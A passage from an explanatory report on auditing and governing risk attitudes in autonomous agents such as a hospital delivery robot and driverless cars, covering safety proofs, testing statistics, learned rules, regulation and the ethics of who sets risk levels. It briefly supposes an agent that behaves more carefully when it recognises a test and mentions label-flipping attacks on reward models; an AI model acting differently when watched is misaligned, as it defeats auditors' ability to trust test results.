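which is less than the proof assumes, so the guarantee lapses. A crash need not follow, because the front car is usually on the same hill. But Koopman and colleagues point out that two cars can have different grip on the same stretch of road. In snow, the front car might brake on a cleared track while the rear car, slightly to one side, has its tyres on ice.

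It is also hard to set an upper limit on how sharply the front car can slow down. The car's owner may have fitted better tyres or brakes, and a boulder falling onto the road could stop the car faster than any brakes would.

If designers assumed the worst about both cars, the gap between them would be too long for other road users to accept on a warm, dry day. Koopman and colleagues calculated the gap for two cars travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h). If the rear car can brake at 0.6 g (0.6 times the acceleration of gravity) and the front car at up to 1 g, the gap is 40.5 metres. If the rear car can manage only 0.05 g and nothing limits how fast the front car stops, the gap is 727 metres.

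The smallest gap they calculated was 1.4 metres, for a rear car with excellent brakes behind one with poor brakes. The original RSS formula gives zero in this case because it compares only where the cars stop, so it misses a collision before then. Strauss and Mitsch's theorem is still correct, because it assumes that the rear car's guaranteed braking is weaker than the front car's maximum. But an auditor who relied on the theorem would have to notice that assumption.

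Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing driving conditions into many narrow sets, such as flat dry motorway or icy hill. Each set gets its own braking limits, its own proof and its own physical test. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has recognised which set it is in. An auditor could rely on the proofs within each set and use statistics to check how often the car chooses the wrong one. Koopman and colleagues leave the mathematics of switching between sets to later work.

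### How much can testing show?

Without a proof, the auditor has to test the agent, and a written α doesn't make this easier. If the maker says that a robot minimises CVaR at α = 0.01, only the worst 100 of 10,000 test episodes count toward the score. At α = 0.0003, the level the hospital would need to limit collisions to one in 100,000 trips, only three episodes would count. If the robot hits somebody once in 100,000 trips on average, about nine in ten batches of 10,000 trips will contain no collision.

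Very low failure rates require enormous amounts of testing. If failures are independent and happen at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To show with 95% confidence that λ is below one in ten million, the auditor needs enough failure-free hours to bring this chance down to 5% at that rate:

T = ln(20) × 10,000,000 ≈ 30 million hours

A thousand cars driving day and night would need almost three and a half years to complete the required 30 million hours. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours. A software update could make the earlier hours irrelevant by changing how the car behaves. Showing that a car meets Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' target of one death per billion hours would take 3 billion hours without a death.

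#### Testing choices instead of accidents

An auditor can learn how cautious a robot is much faster by observing its choices than by counting its accidents. In a simulator, the auditor can set the corridor's collision probability, tell the robot that probability and see which route it takes. If the robot minimises CVaR at α = 0.1 with the hospital's original costs, it should stop using the corridor when the probability rises above one in 300. Ten trials that each halve the remaining range will locate the switching point to within a thousandth of the original range, without any collisions.

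This method also works for a learned attitude to risk, as long as the robot bases its choices on the stated odds. But a switching point alone isn't enough to separate α from the penalty for a collision, as the nurses' choices showed, so the auditor also has to offer choices between two gambles.

These tests miss whatever the auditor doesn't think of, such as the hoses on the ward floor. A single-trip test would never reveal that a robot minimising CVaR over a whole shift takes more risks after a lift failure. Results may not carry over to other kinds of risk, as with Claude Opus 5's answers on rafting and lotteries. An agent that can recognise a test might also be more careful during it than at work.

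### Turning learned caution into readable rules

A learned attitude is easier to inspect if the learning method produces rules. Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, extract rules from expert demonstrations. Their method describes each moment of a demonstration by features such as speed and distance to the nearest car. It finds a feature on which the moments form clusters, divides that feature into intervals around the clusters, and repeats the process within each interval. The resulting boxes contain the experts' behaviour. Anything outside them breaks a rule, and their edges translate into a formula of "and", "or" and simple inequalities.

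An agent then trains with a safety cost of 1 for each violation and a limit on its average cost. After training, Baert and colleagues delete the rules that the agent rarely broke, because those rules probably weren't keeping it from anything rewarding. In a simple navigation example, this cut six rules to one, which requires that y not exceed 0.3 while x is between 0.1 and 0.7.

The case for the method rests on its experiments, because the theory behind it is weaker than Baert and colleagues suggest. They build on Lindner and colleagues' result about mixtures of safe policies, which requires a convex safe set, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the set never leaves it. Joining boxes usually breaks this property, although Baert and colleagues state otherwise. The two boxes in their example form an L, which isn't convex.

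Baert and colleagues tested it on simulated robots that had to reach a goal or push a box while avoiding hazards. The demonstrations came from agents trained with the true safety rules, not from people. New agents using the learned rules came close to the demonstrators' reward and safety cost. The table shows the results when a simple robot used the rules learned in one task to do the other.

| Source of the rules | Reaching a goal: reward / safety cost | Pushing a box: reward / safety cost |
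|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal | 13.9 / 27.9 | 0.6 / 54.5 |
| Pushing a box | 0.5 / 4.5 | 0.6 / 26.2 |

The rules from the goal task were too lax for the pushing task and roughly doubled its safety cost. The rules from the pushing task made the robot so cautious on the goal task that it earned almost no reward. An auditor who had approved either set of rules in its original task would have learned little about its effect in the other.

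Rules learned from highD, the recordings of German motorways, gave better results in driving. Agents trained with them collided and left the road less often than agents with a reward function that engineers had designed for the purpose. Baert and colleagues also print the rules, and a reader can find several oddities:

- Any speed below about 74 km/h is a violation, even if the car is braking for a traffic jam.
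- The basic rule for the car in front requires a gap of 18.8 metres at any speed, and none of the conditional rules requires more than 29.5. At 120 km/h, even the larger figure is only half of the German rule of thumb.
- If the nearest car behind in the left lane is more than 326 metres away, the nearest car ahead in that lane must be less than 345 metres away. In practice this pushes the agent to move left.

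Baert and colleagues themselves call the last rule debatable, and German drivers generally have to keep right. These oddities would have been very hard to find in a neural network's weights, which is a strong argument for readable rules.

Even if the rules are readable, an auditor has to test how often the agent breaks them, because it trains under a limit on average violations and may still break a rule some of the time. The rules also describe where the experts went, but not how they weighed a small chance of harm. Someone has to choose the depth of the tree, too. Deeper trees give stricter rules that follow the demonstrations more closely, but they make the formula longer and harder to read.

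### Tracing one decision

After a collision, an investigator needs a record of what the robot had calculated just before it. The table lists the main items to record for each design and a cause they could reveal.

| Design | What the log should contain | A cause it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR objective | α, estimated odds and costs, total cost so far | A lift failure had used up the shift's budget, so the robot compared averages |
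| Chance constraint | Estimated probability of harm, share of the allowance already used | The model put the collision risk at 1% instead of 2% |
| Shield | Sensor readings, proposed action, any replacement | The camera misidentified a patient as a curtain |
| Learned costs | Version of the reward model, its score for each route | The model put a trip with a collision at 25 instead of 155 |

If the robot learned its penalties, the log shows that it underrated a collision but not why. To find out why, the investigator needs to know who supplied each label, which clips they compared and what instructions they had. Summary figures are not enough, because an attacker could send the robot into the corridor by flipping nine labels in a thousand.

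With records for each rater, the investigator could retrain the reward model without one rater's labels and see whether the robot's choice changed. This is feasible for a small reward model, but probably not for an outsider investigating a large language model. The test also fails if all the raters share a bias, because leaving out any one of them makes little difference.

### What regulators ask for

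On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully driverless cars, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The central requirement is a safety case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft, describes this as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the car poses no unreasonable risk. Manufacturers must also have an audited safety management system covering the car from development through its use on the road, monitor the car's performance and report safety problems.

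The rules should make decisions easier to trace, because cars have to record safety-relevant data. Under the draft, manufacturers must also supply the information that investigators need to interpret it.

The rules contain no equivalent of α or δ. Under the draft, a car's driving "shall not cause a collision", but Sidley notes that the draft sets no numerical performance requirements. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that the car must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. According to a report of the forum's March session, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced*, the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. That is reasonable when a statistical test might take 30 million hours, but it means that a lot depends on how well the authorities can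 challenge a manufacturer's argument.

The rules come in two versions, and neither was binding in early December 2026. One is a regulation for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. A United Nations notice (2026) gave those countries six months from 30 July to object, so the regulation cannot take effect before late January 2027. The other is a global technical regulation. Each country that has signed the underlying agreement decides how much of it to adopt, as NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, explains in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Sidley says the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations.

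#### The European Union's high-risk duties

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems in many other fields. These include risk management, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight, and controls on training data and its labelling. The data controls would be especially useful to someone auditing a learned risk attitude.

But the EU has postponed these duties. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* lists the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems for public authorities have until August 2030. A manufacturer that has lawfully sold a model before its deadline can keep selling it without meeting the new duties, provided the design doesn't change materially.

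Most of the duties may not apply to the hospital robot. The same amendment removed machinery from the products they directly cover, and a robot that only carries medicines would probably count as machinery. The law firm Freshfields notes that medical devices stay fully in scope, so a robot that also monitored patients might be treated differently. The European Commission has to add AI requirements to the machinery rules instead. Until it does, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act, and the general safety requirements for machines still apply. Driverless cars were already outside the direct high-risk duties because the Act leaves them to vehicle law.

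#### Do the rules favour either approach?

As written, the UN rules favour neither designed nor learned caution. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of vehicle safety, calls them "technology neutral" in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would let manufacturers define a competent and careful driver from data on real drivers, from a description of good behaviour, or from both, with no presumption that any of these is better. Manufacturers who used driver data would have to select and process it appropriately, so copying average traffic would not be enough, since many drivers follow too closely.

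A designed limit should make the safety case easier to write. For following distance, a manufacturer could submit a theorem, the reasons for its braking values and a log of every monitor alarm. A manufacturer whose network had learned the distance from drivers would have to rely mostly on tests and road experience. The designed limit's advantage applies only to what the theorem covers. Both kinds of car need extensive camera testing, and a car with a hard-coded α but no proof needs about as much testing as one with a learned attitude to risk.

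Regulators are still working out how to assess learned driving. GlobalAutoRegs lists a UN working group's agenda for 7 to 11 December 2026 that includes the competent-driver standard and end-to-end systems, in which a single network turns sensor data into driving decisions.

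## Who has the right to decide how much risk an agent may take?

An audit can show that the hospital robot minimises CVaR at α = 0.1, but it cannot show that anyone had the right to choose that value. The nurses who use the robot, the company that makes it and a regulator could each claim that right. Even if they agreed on how bad a collision is and how often it happens, they could still want different settings, because a nurse thinks about one trip while a manufacturer thinks about thousands.

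In *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma (2021) explains why the number of trips matters. A machine that cannot bear moral responsibility acts as a moral proxy for people who can. In *Risk imposition by artificial agents*, Thoma uses the term "moral proxy problem" for the question of which people the machine represents. It might represent an individual, such as its user or the person whose job it has taken over, or people who control many machines at once, such as designers and regulators.

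### One rescue or a hundred

Thoma's main example is a rescue centre with one team and two accidents. Sending the team to the first accident saves one person for certain. Sending it to the second has an even chance of saving three people or nobody. That saves 1.5 people on average, so a risk-neutral centre would choose the second. Thoma thinks a human coordinator who chose the first would be neither irrational nor immoral, even though every life counts equally. If a machine acts in place of that coordinator, it should follow the judgment people reach after careful thought, so it will sometimes have to be risk-averse.

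A designer who programs the centre settles many such cases at once. Over 100 independent cases, always choosing the first accident saves 100 people. Always choosing the second saves 150 on average, and Thoma puts the chance of saving fewer than 100 at less than 0.5% (it is about 0.04%). Insisting on certainty then looks unreasonable, so a machine that stands in for the designer should be risk-neutral in each case, even though the options and odds are the same as before.

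The same reversal occurs in traffic. A self-driving car approaches a pedestrian beside a broken-down vehicle. If the car stays in its lane, the pedestrian has a 0.3% chance of stumbling into its path and dying. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. Some careful drivers would stay in lane to rule out killing two people. But over 100,000 such cases, staying in lane kills 300 people on average, while changing lanes kills 200. The chance that changing lanes kills more than 250 is only about 0.7%.

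The designer needs more cases when the risky option is only slightly better on average. Thoma also considers a version of the rescue in which the second accident offers only a 34% chance of saving three people, or 1.02 on average. Over 100 cases, the risk-neutral policy would then have about a 46% chance of saving fewer people than the cautious one. Bringing that down to 0.5% would take more than 30,000 cases, which a rescue service might never see.

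Individual users can also face many similar gambles. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that many people would refuse a single coin toss to win $1,000 or lose $750 but would accept a hundred such tosses. If an agent makes the same small gamble for its user hundreds of times, the user has their own reason to move towards risk neutrality. The user and designer disagree most sharply about decisions that are rare and serious for each user but common across all users.

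### Ten thousand trips down the corridor

The hospital robot's average penalty for taking the corridor is 8 per trip, with a standard deviation of 21. Over 10,000 independent trips, the total penalty averages 80,000, with a standard deviation of 21 × √10,000, or 2,100. The long route's total for the same number of trips is 100,000. The corridor would turn out worse only if the robot hit at least 334 people instead of the expected 200, and the chance of that is less than one in a quadrillion.

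This seems to support the risk-neutral robot, but both of Thoma's examples compare lives with lives, whereas the hospital is trading injuries for time. The robot hits about 200 people in the corridor and would hit nobody on the long route. Using the corridor saves 50,000 units of delay and causes 30,000 units of harm, and the harm figure depends on the penalty the designer chose for a collision. Large numbers make the total predictable, but that penalty may still be wrong.

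How cautious a robot using conditional value at risk (CVaR) is depends on whether an episode is one trip or a whole year. A designer who treats episode length as a technical setting could therefore take a side in the moral proxy problem without noticing.

#### When robots fail together

The small standard deviation depends on the trips being independent, which Thoma states as a condition of her argument. Robots that run the same software may not meet it. If the costs of any two trips have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the total over n trips is

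21 × √(n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

Across 10,000 trips, a correlation of 0.01 between them raises the standard deviation of the total from 2,100 to about 21,100, slightly more than the corridor's average advantage of 20,000. Adding more trips hardly helps, because the standard deviation then grows almost as fast as the average advantage.

A software fault could produce such a correlation. Suppose the robot's software has a 10% chance of containing a fault that makes it hit somebody on 11% of trips, while without the fault it hits somebody on 1%. The average collision rate is still 2%, but 10,000 trips through the corridor cost about 215,000 with the fault and 65,000 without it. The chance of doing worse than the long route has risen from almost zero to 10%.

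A risk-neutral designer would still choose the corridor, because the average total is still 80,000. A designer who minimised the CVaR of the total would choose the long route at any α below about 0.43. The designer's risk attitude therefore now matters even in the aggregate view.

The hospital can limit the damage by not committing to all 10,000 trips in advance. After 200 trips, it should have seen about 22 collisions if the robot has the fault and about two if it doesn't. If the hospital then switched the robot to the long route, the faulty robot's total would be about 102,300, only 2.3% more than if it had never used the corridor. This works if the fault shows up gradually in one building. If a thousand hospitals installed the faulty software overnight and each ran ten trips the next day, the robots would hit about 1,100 people before anyone could learn much from the first collisions.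 Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of flash crashes in financial markets dominated by high-frequency trading, where many fast systems act in similar ways.

#### A predictable total made of individual gambles

Even when failures are independent, a large number of trips makes only the total cost predictable. Suppose each of the 10,000 trips serves a different patient, who receives the medicine sooner and bears the whole risk of being hit. If every patient weighs risk by Buchak's function r(p) = p², each scores the corridor at 10.9 and the long route at 10, where lower is better. They would all choose the long route, but a designer who adds up the costs would send every robot through the corridor.

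Mogensen (2022) analyses a smaller case of this kind in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*. Two people each have a welfare of 5. A coin toss would give one of them 11 and the other nothing, so their total welfare is certain to rise from 10 to 11. But with r(p) = p², each person values the toss at 0.25 × 11 = 2.75, so the sum of their valuations falls from 10 to 5.5.

Mogensen argues that respecting people's risk attitudes means evaluating the gamble for each person first and then adding up the results. This approach also has a drawback, because anyone who refuses the coin toss gives up a higher total welfare however the coin lands, and so cannot hold that total welfare is all that matters. Thoma's aggregate view avoids this result, but only by overriding an attitude that both people share.

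Compensation could narrow the gap. If the hospital could spread the losses from collisions evenly over all 10,000 patients, each would face a nearly certain loss of 8, which even a cautious patient would accept in place of 10. Insurance does this well for late deliveries and lost money, but badly for a broken hip, because the injured patient still bears the injury even when others share the bill.

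### Should users decide?

The best argument for letting users choose is that reasonable people disagree about risk. If no single attitude is correct, companies and governments arguably shouldn't impose one, and adjustable settings would let individuals decide. Thoma notes that people who propose adjustable ethics settings for machines usually forget to include a setting for risk. She adds that users must live with the memory of an accident and may feel responsible for it, which is a heavy burden if the machine took a gamble they would have refused.

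User settings also answer a question from a reader's comment on Thoma's article, which is how a programmer should decide which choice to build in if a human coordinator may choose either accident. Human judgment cannot settle this, but with a user setting the programmer does not need to know the answer.

Advocates of user control often object that a fixed setting would be paternalistic, overriding people's choices for their own good. Thoma replies that this argument is circular, because overriding a choice is paternalistic only if the choice belonged to the user, which is the point in dispute. In her traffic example, the car's own passenger is safe either way and all the danger falls on the pedestrian and the people in the other car, so a limit on risk would be for their good rather than the passenger's.

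A visitor in the hospital corridor has likewise not agreed to the nurse's setting. The hospital could not ask everybody who might walk past, and giving each of them a veto would stop every robot. Clatterbuck and colleagues quote a less demanding standard from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson: exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if the risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Exposing patients to the risk might meet this standard if they receive their medicines sooner. Exposing a cleaner who spends all day in the corridor and receives no medicines seems harder to justify. The hospital would have to give the cleaner some other benefit or reduce the risk.

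Users can also harm one another when each chooses separately. For example, two wards might let their robots take shortcuts through each other's corridors. A ward gains 5 from each shortcut, but there is a 4% chance of a collision in which the other ward loses 150, an average loss of 6 per trip. Each ward does better by choosing the shortcut whatever the other does, but when both choose it, each ends up worse off by 1 than if neither had. Both would benefit from a common rule that forbids the shortcut. Thoma describes a similar problem with cars that give extra weight to their own passengers' lives.

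### Representatives and tools

Whether a user should set an agent's risk attitude may depend on what the agent is for. Clatterbuck and colleagues explain that a proxy copies its user's attitude because it represents that person, while an off-the-shelf tool only has to produce good results.

The distinction matters because some people value a risk attitude only as a strategy for getting what they want, while others would mind an unwanted gamble even if it paid off. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a cautious client whose financial adviser secretly stakes their retirement savings on an extremely risky bet and wins. A client who cares only about money has lost nothing. But the adviser has taken something from a client who also cares about how other people treat their money, and a tool with a good record would not be enough to satisfy that client.

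An assistant that writes emails and arranges meetings in its user's name has to act roughly as the user would, so it makes sense for it to defer to the user's attitude to risk. For a tool, a user may only need an informed choice between a few products, which they can make without knowing what a risk function is. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a brokerage's comparison of model portfolios, in which $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014 grows to about $390,000 in the conservative portfolio and $892,000 in the aggressive one. The largest loss along the way was 14% for the conservative portfolio and 44% for the aggressive one.

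Clatterbuck and colleagues describe several designs between full user control and full developer control. The table applies these designs to the hospital robot, starting with the least developer control.

| Design | How the hospital robot would get its risk attitude |
|---|---|
| Pure deference | It copies the nurse who sends it |
| Deference with guardrails | It copies the nurse unless her attitude is unreasonable |
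| Partly adjustable default | It starts with the maker's setting and moves slightly towards hers |
| Demographic calibration | It uses an attitude that is common among nurses |
| Menu | She picks one of several robots with fixed attitudes |
| Fixed by setting | The maker chooses one attitude for wards and another for the basement |
| One fixed attitude | The maker chooses a single attitude for every situation |

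Deferring entirely to the nurse seems wrong for this robot, because the nurse doesn't represent the visitors or the cleaners. Clatterbuck and colleagues similarly argue that a driver who likes to go 30 miles per hour over the speed limit should not get a car that does the same.

### Choosing for people whose attitude is unknown

The robot's maker will never know the risk attitude of everyone in the corridor. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), also by Thoma, asks whether a person who chooses for somebody else may use any rational risk attitude, must use a particular one or must defer to the other person's. Lara Buchak's Risk Principle, from *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017), combines the last two options. Under this principle, the chooser uses the other person's attitude if it is known and otherwise assumes the most cautious reasonable attitude.

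Mogensen recounts Buchak's main example. An acquaintance has either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would leave mild pain from a pulled muscle and moderate pain from a spasm. Buchak thinks most of us would apply ice unless a pulled muscle was very unlikely. Another of her examples, which Clatterbuck and colleagues quote, is closer to the hospital corridor. A carpool driver would need everyone's permission to set off with broken seatbelts, but not to make everyone late by repairing them.

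The principle is useful only if somebody can say how cautious a reasonable person may be. Buchak suggests that caring five times as much about the worse half of outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit. For a CVaR agent, that means α = 0.6, which gives the worse half five-sixths of the weight. By coincidence, the robot's two routes tie at this setting. The function r(p) = p^2.585 gives the two halves the same weights, but a robot using it would score the corridor at 12.6 and take the long route. The limit fixes the total weight on the worse half but not how much of it goes to the worst 2%, which is what matters for rare accidents.

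Taken literally, Buchak's limit would also make the hospital's α = 0.1 unreasonably cautious, because that setting gives no weight to the better half of outcomes. Many patients would probably think this much caution is reasonable.

#### Is it always safer to assume caution?

Clatterbuck and colleagues object that the Risk Principle counts the harm of exposing people to losses but neglects the harm of denying them gains. A client whose adviser is too cautious is less likely to lose money but also less likely to become rich, and could reasonably complain. Treating losses as more important than missed gains is itself a form of risk aversion, so the principle partly assumes what it is meant to justify. The objection is strong for savings, where gains and losses are both in money, but weaker in the corridor, where one person gets a slightly faster delivery and another risks injury.

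Hecht (2021) argues in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices* that it is sometimes permissible to choose a riskier option for another person even when its average outcome is worse. She finds this easiest to justify when all the options are bad. That might cover a last-chance treatment for a dying patient, but it would not cover a choice between a corridor and a detour.

Buchak also extends her view from choices for one person to the distribution of benefits among many, and in a 2026 conference talk she argued that the two problems are tightly connected. In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, Weithman (2025) rejects an important premise of this extension, that people agreeing on a social contract should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. His criticism threatens the extension more than the Risk Principle, which Buchak supports with examples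 about individuals. But a hospital robot needs something like the extension, because it serves one person while endangering another.

### Who answers for a collision?

People who set an agent's risk attitude should expect to answer for the results. Some philosophers fear that autonomous machines will create responsibility gaps, in which a machine does serious harm and nobody is responsible. As Clatterbuck and colleagues present the argument, neither the developer nor the user can control everything an autonomous machine does, and the machine isn't the kind of thing that can be morally responsible.

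Their answer, taken from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, is that machines act together with the people who design and supervise them. If an adult persuades a child to rob a bank, the adult is responsible even if the child holds the gun. Nyholm applies this to two crashes in 2016. Tesla expected the driver of a Model S on autopilot to watch the road and take over, so the driver could share responsibility for the crash. In Nyholm's account, the person in a Google test car had no such role, because Google monitored and updated the car. Google accepted some responsibility for that crash.

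Appointing a human supervisor does not guarantee effective supervision. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes and could not identify what was in front of it. It warned the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had disabled an automatic braking system that would probably have prevented the crash. Federal investigators found that the probable cause was Vasquez being distracted by a phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety culture. Vasquez says she was checking work messages as instructed, while Uber says she was supposed to check them only when she wasn't driving. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to a lesser offence.

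Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that a developer can make users legally liable without giving them real control. A nurse who has half a second to approve a robot's route has not chosen its risk attitude. Thoma adds that it would be unfair to blame users for gambles that make sense only across thousands of cases. If a company chooses risk neutrality because it improves the total outcome across all cases, the company, or all its customers together, should pay for the accidents included in that total.

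#### What developers owe people

Developers have duties even if no accident happens. Clatterbuck and colleagues start from the duty of care in negligence law, which requires people to take reasonable care not to injure anyone their actions could foreseeably affect. A driver who never has their brakes checked is negligent, and one who drives knowing the brakes are faulty is reckless. By the same reasoning, a developer who releases an agent without testing how it behaves under different risk attitudes would be negligent, and one who sells a setting they know is dangerous would be reckless.

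They also want developers to publish the results in a form users can understand. For a travel assistant, the results would include how many flights each version misses and how long its users wait in airports. For the hospital, they would include the average delay and the number of collisions per 10,000 trips at each setting. This disclosure lets buyers share responsibility for the risk they choose. It does much less for bystanders, who don't choose a setting, so developers owe them limits as well as information.

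### What would give a number authority?

A learned risk attitude gets its authority from the people who supplied the data, so it matters who they were. Between 2016 and 2020, MIT's Moral Machine website asked people worldwide whom a crashing car should spare. Thoma doubts that designers should rely on their answers. The website showed extreme cases without uncertainty, and people's judgments about situations they have never thought about can be unreliable. Traffic recordings have a different weakness. The German drivers in the highD recordings never agreed to set a standard for anybody, and a motorway has no pedestrians whose views or behaviour could balance theirs.

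Even with a representative sample, whoever chooses how to combine the answers can decide the result when people disagree. Suppose 60 of 100 hospital staff are risk-neutral and the other 40 want α = 0.1. The robot takes the corridor if the hospital uses a majority vote or the average α, which is 0.64. But if the hospital averages people's scores for the corridor, it gets 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 35 = 18.8, and the robot takes the long route. Buchak's principle would probably also protect the cautious minority, though perhaps not as much as they want.

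If designers pick the number, they need some other source of authority. Thoma's argument gives anyone who controls thousands of machines a good reason to consider the total risk across all of them. It doesn't show that a manufacturer may decide what an injury is worth or who should bear the risk. The teams that told Knox and colleagues they had tuned their reward functions by trial and error did not report consulting anyone on either question. Clatterbuck and colleagues worry that a few companies could end up making choices that millions of people used to make for themselves. Voters can remove a president who takes too many risks, but they have no such power over a company's default setting. The new UN driving rules went through a public process, but they let manufacturers choose the numbers.

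Clatterbuck and colleagues also think that developers' risk attitudes deserve some weight, since developers share responsibility for what their agents do. That is a good reason to let a company refuse to sell a bold setting, but a much weaker reason to let it impose one on strangers.

A public process could bring together nurses, patients, cleaners and the manufacturer, but Thoma points out that people cannot negotiate a shared answer until they agree whether the question is about one choice or thousands. For the robot, a setting of α = 0.1 allows a collision on up to one trip in 300, or about 33 people hit in 10,000 trips. People may well react differently to these two descriptions, so the hospital should show them both before asking for a decision.

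## How can designed limits and learned preferences be combined?

The hospital can split the decision about risk between groups. It could fix a minimum distance from people and let nurses teach the robot everything else. The robot could instead learn a cost function from people's choices, with the designer adding caution in case it has misread them. Or the hospital could approve a few values of α and use the nurses' answers to select one.

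### A boundary around learned behaviour

A control barrier function, or barrier for short, is a formula that keeps a system inside a safe region. It gives every situation a score h, which is positive if the situation is safe and negative if it isn't. Each action must then satisfy

(h_next − h_now) / Δt + k × h_now ≥ 0

where Δt is the length of a time step and k is a constant that the designer chooses. The robot may approach the boundary, but it has to slow down as it gets closer. Suppose h is the distance to the nearest person minus one metre, k is 0.5 per second, and the person stands still. At three metres the robot may approach at 1 metre per second, and at 1.5 metres only at 0.25. At one metre it may not come any closer.

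Yang, Chen and Gombolay (2022), in *Safe Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Control Barrier Function*, used barriers to make learning from demonstrations safer. They trained a neural network to compute h from demonstrations, which they assumed were safe, and from 1,024 situations their code generated close to obstacles. They then penalised the agent during training for actions that broke the barrier condition. Collisions fell by 16% and 20% in two versions of a driving simulation and by 49% in a drone simulation, while the agents reached their goals about as often as before. But the car in the harder driving simulation still collided at a rate of 0.80 per run, because an agent can always accept a penalty to reach its goal.

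Two years later, in *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the team used the barrier as a shield that filters a learned policy's actions. Users supply both kinds of example. They can't safely demonstrate a collision, so they show the robot situations that feel nearly dangerous, for instance by moving an arm close to it while it stands still. At each step, the policy proposes a batch of actions. The shield predicts the result of each one, discards those that break the barrier condition and averages the rest. It also checks the average, because averaging "pass on the left" and "pass on the right" could send the robot straight into somebody. If the average fails, the robot takes the safe action closest to the average. If too few of the proposed actions are safe, the shield widens the search, mainly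 along the directions that look dangerous. A robot heading for a person would therefore consider a wider range of speeds, including braking.

The table compares the shielded agent with one that used ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

| Task | Success: unshielded / shielded | Danger: unshielded / shielded |
|---|---|---|
| Driving among 16 moving cars (simulated) | 47% / 49% | 75% / 4% |
| Pushing a top-heavy block (simulated) | 53% / 97% | 31% / 0% |
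| Cutting food near a human arm (real robot) | 80% / 90% | 100% / 0% |

These improvements are large, and they didn't reduce the success rate. The comparison favours the shield, though, because only the shielded agent had seen examples of near-danger. The cutting test also had only ten runs per method. A robot with a 25% chance of touching somebody with the knife on each run would still have about a 6% chance of completing ten runs without touching anyone.

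#### When users draw the boundary

In this design, users set the outer limit, while designers choose k and supply the model that predicts the robot's movements. To test whether a personal limit was worthwhile, Yang and colleagues had a robot serve coffee to 12 people as they reached for books. Some versions used a barrier learned from the participant's own examples, and others used one learned from everybody's. One participant felt that a robot with the pooled barrier was "aiming the coffee cup to my face", while another found that barrier overly safe.

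The robot that had learned its movements from the whole group and its barrier from the individual received the highest ratings, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Its average safety rating was 35.4 out of 42, compared with 35.3 with the pooled barrier.

Users set the boundary, so their mistakes can put it in the wrong place. If a nurse marks a dangerous distance as safe, the shield will allow it. Even a barrier that Yang and colleagues trained on 1,600 perfectly labeled examples accepted about 4% of the unsafe states in a simple test. The learned barriers became too lenient when unsafe examples were too scarce. The threshold was one unsafe example for every two safe ones in the driving task and one for every four in the block task.

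Yang and colleagues also report strong performance with up to half of the labels wrong. This result is hard to interpret because randomly flipping half the labels in a set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples would leave no information about which examples are safe. Either the flips weren't random or something other than the labels kept the robot safe, so a hospital shouldn't count on this tolerance.

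The published procedure also has no fallback. If no safe action exists, the shield widens its search indefinitely. A hospital would have to add a fallback, such as stopping and calling a nurse.

#### When designers draw it

A designer can prevent labels from changing the safety boundary by fixing it in advance. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, did this for robot arms that had learned from demonstrations to sort blocks, take a block from a person's hand and put a fork in a person's mouth. The limits follow a technical specification for robots that work near people. In the sorting task, the robot had to be stationary whenever contact was possible. In the feeding task, it could touch the face only if its kinetic energy was at most a thousandth of a joule.

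Without a filter, the learned policies completed 79% of their runs, but every run broke a safety limit. The demonstrations alone had not taught the robots to be safe around a moving person.

Adding a barrier made the robot safer, but it often failed at its task. In the sorting task, success fell from 77% to 43% because the barrier pushed the arm away from the person and into positions the demonstrations had never covered, and the policy often couldn't recover. Römer and colleagues therefore replaced the barrier with a filter that lets the arm slow down or stop but never leave its intended path. With the filter, success was 80%, with no violations. In simulation, success was 4% with the barrier and 69% with the filter under the same no-contact rule.

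Georgia Tech's shield may have avoided this problem by choosing mostly among actions that the learned policy proposed. But the tasks were different, so the comparison is loose.

With Römer and colleagues' filter, a bad demonstration can make the robot put blocks in the wrong box, but it can't raise the permitted force of contact. That guarantee depends on the designer's assumptions about how accurately the sensors locate people and how fast people can move. If a person blocks the path, the robot waits, which works when the person is about to move on, but a parked hospital bed could hold up a delivery indefinitely. Römer and colleagues leave planning around stationary obstacles to later work.

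### Caution about having misread people

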